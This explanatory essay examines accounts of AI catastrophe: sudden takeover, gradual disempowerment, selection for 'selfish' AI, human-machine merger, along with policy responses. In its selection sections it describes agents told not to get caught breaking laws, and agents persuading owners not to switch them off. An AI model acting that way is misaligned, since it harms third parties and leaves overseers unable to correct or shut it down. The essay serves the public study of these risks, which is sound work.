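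People also have trouble judging how much to trust the AI. In the mathematical model of *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), an ideal reasoner with AI advice is never less accurate than the person or the AI alone. Real workers' accuracy rose 21 percentage points with the AI's help, but they gave its evidence only 0.285 times the ideal weight. Such distrust reduces accuracy when the AI is much better than the person, as does too much trust when the person has noticed something the AI missed.

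Developers can help by training AI for the cases that people find difficult. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combined specialised models that were each less accurate than a standard AI, but their team with a person was more accurate. The study simulated the team's decisions using a model of when people defer to AI, so real people might gain less.

A person therefore still improves the result where people outperform AI, or where the two make different mistakes and someone can tell whose judgement to trust. Examples include difficult images and long, open-ended work; OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with tasks of several hours. Where AI already makes a well-defined decision much better than people do, a person is more likely to make the result worse, unless she has information the AI lacks, such as what a patient told her in the corridor.

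Other human roles do not depend on people being more accurate than AI. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one is expressing a preference rather than predicting a correct answer, and a jury's verdict has authority partly because the jurors are citizens. People could keep these roles however capable AI became, but laws and institutions would have to reserve them for people, because employers would no longer need people to get the best result.

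## Whether co-evolution would keep people safe

Premise 4 describes people as static and separate from machines, so it does not fit people who change along with their machines. But changing in this way would keep people safe only if the five premises described the only way AI could end human control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats a gradual loss of control, involving many AI systems and no single culprit or decisive event, as a separate pathway to catastrophe.

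### One chain or several paths

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. Suppose each premise has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 33%. If co-evolution cuts the chance of premise 4 to 20%, the overall chance falls to 8%.

If there is also a second, independent path to disaster with a 20% chance, casting doubt on premise 4 lowers the total risk from 46% to 27%. Refuting the chain completely would still leave a 20% risk.

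However, the two paths may not be independent. People who depend on machines for most of what they do are less likely to face them as a separate opponent but more likely to lose control of their affairs bit by bit. If closer ties to machines raised the risk from the second path to 40%, the total would be 45%, almost what it was at the start. These numbers are only an illustration of how co-evolution could change the kind of danger people face without reducing it much.

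Luuk breaks a fast catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, into six conditions and finds that some routes don't require all of them. In one, a device that could cause a catastrophe already exists, and a machine only needs to get past the narrow barrier around it. Pinker's point that knowledge takes time and experiments is a good objection to routes that depend on new inventions, but a weak one to this route.

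### Why economies and governments have served people

The best-known account of a slower path is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, with no sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because these systems needed people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also have influence simply because the systems can't work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

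In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies make things people want because people can pay for them, and most people get that money by doing work companies need. If AI did the work, the money would by default stop going to them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. If AI triples production and their share falls to 25%, workers receive 75 units. They are richer, but they direct 25% of spending instead of 60%. If their share falls to 10%, they receive 30 units, half as much as before. AI companies might also bid up the price of land and energy, so those 30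 units would buy less than before.

Owning shares might protect some people, but perhaps not for long. English landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

States have also needed people as taxpayers, educated workers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it hardly taxes them. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a state with automated surveillance and weapons would not need their obedience.

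The oil comparison is suggestive, but oil does not always have this effect. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. Democracies also pay pensions to people whose labour they no longer need. But most voters in these democracies still work and expect to grow old, so pensions are weak evidence that a society in which hardly anyone works would support its people.

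The argument about culture is that AI could remove a limit on harmful ideas. A belief that ruined the people who held it usually died out with them, but if AI systems can spread ideas among themselves, an idea could survive without any human believers. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. People did much of the spreading, and the harm was slight.

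Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to correct another moves the problem from one to the other. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people who once supported the state with their taxes would depend on it for their income. They would lose power over the state while it gained power over them. A basic income could still be far better than poverty, but it would leave people relying on the goodwill of whoever ran the state.

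They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of the danger in the 2030s. Like MIRI's 90%, this estimate is one person's judgement.

### How a firm loses the power to take decisions back

A hypothetical food wholesaler makes a profit of 3% on its sales. It lets an AI system forecast demand, so less food spoils and its costs fall by 1% of sales. A year later the system also places the orders, which saves another 1%. The system goes on to set prices, choose suppliers, hire warehouse staff and decide where to build the next warehouse, with a similar saving each time.

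Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how human supervision of an AI system would fade. At first, people check everything the system does. After months without a mistake, checking looks like a waste of money, and managers who have learned to trust the system give it vaguer instructions. Eventually it gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because it cannot carry out its plans without them.

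The wholesaler's rivals do the same, and competition turns the savings into lower prices. A firm that hasn't yet handed over a decision must then follow or close, even though the first firm did so by choice. After six handovers, prices are about 6% lower and profit is still 3%. If the directors then took back all six decisions, costs would rise by about 6% of sales and the firm would lose money.

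The directors could afford to take back one decision, which would cut their profit to about 2%. Finding someone to make it would be harder. The buyers who knew the suppliers have left, and young people stopped training as buyers once they expected the job to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it can begin before the machines are good enough to replace anyone. The system also bases its prices on the orders it places, so a new buyer would have to work around choices that nobody at the company can explain.

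Nobody in this story makes an obvious mistake, and the AI does what its owners ask at every step. The directors would lose control even if the AI had no aims of its own, so the story does not depend on premise 3. For this to become a catastrophe rather than one wholesaler's trouble, the same thing would have to happen in most industries and in government, and people would have to fail to stop it over many years.

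### Selection for systems that spread

Hendrycks thinks competition would also change the machines. He argues that AI systems already meet the three conditions for natural selection, so he expects the most widespread systems to be "selfish", meaning they behave in ways that increase their own spread at the expense of others. They need not intend this. Male lions that kill their rivals' cubs are not trying to spread their genes, but they leave more offspring than they would if they spared the cubs.

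Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some profitable illegal ones. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Being useful helps a system spread, but so does seeming useful, and an agent that persuades its owners not to switch it off will outlast one that doesn't.

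Hendrycks defines selfish behavior so broadly that the label alone is no cause for alarm. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but a washing machine that replaces a laundry worker would also meet that standard. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, likewise counts an AI as selfish when it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. People may want such systems anyway, though building them may still be unwise.

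Selection can also favour kindness. People bred dogs that were friendly to them, and customers abandon a chatbot that insults them. Hendrycks recognises that evolution sometimes produces cooperation but doubts that AI development provides the right conditions. His case is strongest when an AI benefits its buyer but harms someone else. A company may be happy with an agent that breaks pollution laws without getting caught, and the people downstream have no say in which agent the company buys.

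Hendrycks also addresses the hope that mixed groups of people and machines will outperform machines alone. He accepts that varied groups often make better decisions and that this may give people a place at first. But he argues that adding far less capable members does not make a group more accurate.

### Genes, culture and machines change at different speeds

Co-evolution protects a species only if the species can keep up with its partner. Genes spread slowly. The ability to digest milk as an adult, for example, took thousands of years to become common. Culture spreads much faster. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* points out that a group can learn a new tool or practice from its neighbours, which may, within a few generations, transform the conditions it lives in.

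Hendrycks expects machines to change faster still, with millions or billions of AI generations in one human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations would be one every 42 minutes, and a billion would be one every two and a half seconds. A program can edit a copy of itself that quickly, but selection also requires the copies to run long enough to show which does better. Nobody can tell in two and a half seconds whether a new version runs a warehouse better than the old one. For many traits that matter to people, such as honesty towards customers, selection can go no faster than the market responds, and customers may take months to notice a difference.

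Even months are much less time than societies need to respond. Kulveit and colleagues write of cultural "antibodies", the habits people slowly develop against things like spam and online propaganda. If such a habit takes ten years to develop and a new model arrives every six months, twenty models will come out before people adjust to the first. Faster testing of ideas would also let AI find more addictive entertainment and more persuasive conspiracy theories before people learned to resist them. This difference in speed would be dangerous even if the models' only goal were to please their users.

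### What the parts of a merger lose

A complete merger would solve the problem of speed, because people and machines would succeed or fail together. However, Rainey warns in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that in every known transition the parts lost much of their autonomy. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently, and only a few of the cells in an animal's body give rise to offspring.

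When an archaeon and a bacterium merged to form the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey finds nothing in evolutionary theory to guarantee that the lineage that starts a merger will control the result. People made AI, but they could become like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate parts of the new individual. In a company that reproduced by copying its AI, employees would probably keep their jobs only while they followed the system's routines.

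Michael Hochberg, Rainey's co-author, is less worried. In the press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many evolutionary transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. According to the same release, AI evolving under Darwinian rules could become unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable.

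Hochberg's reassurance concerns the stability of the whole system, but people care what happens to its parts. Mitochondria have thrived and are now in nearly every animal and plant cell, but few people would accept such a life in exchange for the survival of their species. Biological mergers therefore offer some hope that humanity would survive, but very little that it would avoid the permanent loss of control feared in the apocalyptic account.

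### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out people's ability to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He finds that the feedback in them always makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the image of technology opening a door that people can still choose whether to go through.

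One of Hendrycks's own examples of evolution outside biology, the history of web browsers, supports this reply. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer every advantage, even preventing users from removing it, yet people switched to better browsers until the company gave up. Users decided which browser spread, but they could see that Internet Explorer was slow and full of errors, and switching cost them almost nothing. The wholesaler's directors would find it much harder to see what they had lost, and changing course would be very expensive.

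Jedlička is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. The tobacco case can support either side, since the companies delayed regulation for a long time and then largely lost.

Jedlička also does not promise that resistance would make people safe. He expects major social conflict, and he coins the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that the bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Human agency makes gradual disempowerment less certain, but it also creates other risks.

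Laws can also change the incentives. If every wholesaler had to employ human buyers, all their costs would rise by about 1% and customers would pay slightly more, but no firm would lose business to a domestic competitor. That would be a small cost for some protection against the risks of replacing people. The rule would be much harder to maintain if AI gave foreign wholesalers a 30% advantage, and a country that applied such rules to its army might also worry about becoming weaker than its rivals. Institutions therefore have the best chance of keeping people in important roles while machines are only slightly better.

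Finally, machines depend on people to build power stations, repair data centres and supply chips. This gives people leverage today, and it is one reason Lee prefers to think of bad outcomes as illnesses rather than invasions. But Kulveit and colleagues fear losing this kind of protection. Each improvement in robotics would weaken people's leverage, and they might not notice until they tried to use it.

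### Evidence of dependence and lost skill

There is much more argument about dependence than evidence of it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) cites a study by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, who reported that people who relied on tools such as ChatGPT for writing had less activity in brain regions associated with memory and creativity. This would be expected of anyone getting help, just as a person with a calculator does less arithmetic, and it does not show that they had become worse writers. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to take the tool away after long use and compare former users with similar people who never had it.

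El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also warn against blaming AI for older trends. IQ scores had stopped rising or begun to fall in several rich countries before many people used AI, and literacy and numeracy show similar declines. Possible causes include more screen time and less reading, though AI might make these trends worse.

Working habits provide more direct evidence of dependence. Some programmers refused to join METR's experiments because they might have had to work without AI. They may have kept all their old skills and just disliked working more slowly, but an employer who wanted them to stop using AI would face the same refusal. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed an AI model to read the agents' transcripts. This is a clearer case of dependence, because people could no longer check on AI without using AI.

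So far these changes have not pushed many people out of work. Noah Smith wrote in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (Noahpinion, July 2026) that AI had overtaken people at a startling range of mental tasks, yet most people still commuted to paid work at a computer. Employment had not changed much, and there were slightly more long-distance lorry drivers than a decade earlier. The later stages of gradual disempowerment, in which most people lose their income and political influence, therefore remain a forecast. Steady employment is only weak evidence against that forecast, because the wholesaler could hand over its most important decisions to AI while most of its staff were still driving lorries.

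### The same questions without an explosion

Smith returned to the subject in a November 2026 post on Noahpinion and argued that the debate about an intelligence explosion matters less than people think. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years if it keeps improving at its present steady rate. He points out that nobody counts AI's sudden rise in mathematics as an explosion. He doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than steady progress, or even that people could tell the two apart.

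Even the sceptics expect a great deal of change. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects AI to improve very fast compared with nearly any other technology.

Smith also doubts that slowing AI down would help if an explosion is possible. Halving the rate of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks frightened governments could slow progress but not halt it, for the reasons Vinge gave. Once the explosion began, research on controlling AI would immediately fall behind.

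He is right that a slow arrival at superhuman AI raises most of the same questions about who controls it and what people will live on. His case against delay is weaker. Gradual disempowerment is partly a race between machines and institutions, so five more years could allow another general election or two and a chance to pass laws while people still have bargaining power. A slow transition also makes mistakes easier to correct, because the public can watch the first wholesalers get into trouble before the rest of the economy follows them.

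Smith adds that a technology usually spreads quickly through an industry once it becomes worth adopting, as electricity did, so each invention causes many "little local Singularities". If AI follows this pattern, a country's total output could rise smoothly while one occupation after another changed within a few years. National statistics would then give little warning of changes in any one occupation.

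### What each account asks of policy

People who fear a sudden takeover want developers to stop. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in autumn 2026 that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. In 2019, he had considered a sudden takeover unlikely and instead described a slow catastrophe in which society gets steadily better at pursuing whatever it can measure. His change of emphasis is a reason to prepare for both outcomes.

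| Account | Main danger | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | A system with the wrong aims overpowers people | A halt or pause in development until control is much better |
| Gradual disempowerment | People hand over decisions until they have no influence | Limits on AI's authority, taxes on AI revenue, human roles, international agreements |
| Selection | Competition favours systems that spread at people's expense | Safer motives in AI agents, limits on their actions, institutions that reward cooperation |
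| Merger | People become a subordinate part of the whole | Public decisions about how society integrates AI |
| Steady progress | Superhuman AI arrives without an explosion | Plans that do not depend on whether an explosion happens |

Each of these policies can fail against the dangers that the others address. A pause in training would not stop the wholesaler from handing more decisions to the models it already has. A tax on AI revenue would give people an income but would do nothing about an agent hidden inside an AI company.

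Limits on what AI systems may do without permission would help in both cases. Luuk prefers them to limits on intelligence and also recommends keeping dangerous knowledge out of the systems' reach. In his simulation of a digital field, mandatory approvals cut a highly intelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The highly intelligent agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval takes up a larger share of its time. But the simulated approvals always take as long as the rules require. A tired official who approves every request in two seconds would not provide this protection, and competition would encourage companies to hire officials who do the same.

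Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI would probably be only stopgaps, since the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They do propose ways to measure it, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. Statistical offices could start collecting such figures now, while people still make most of the decisions.
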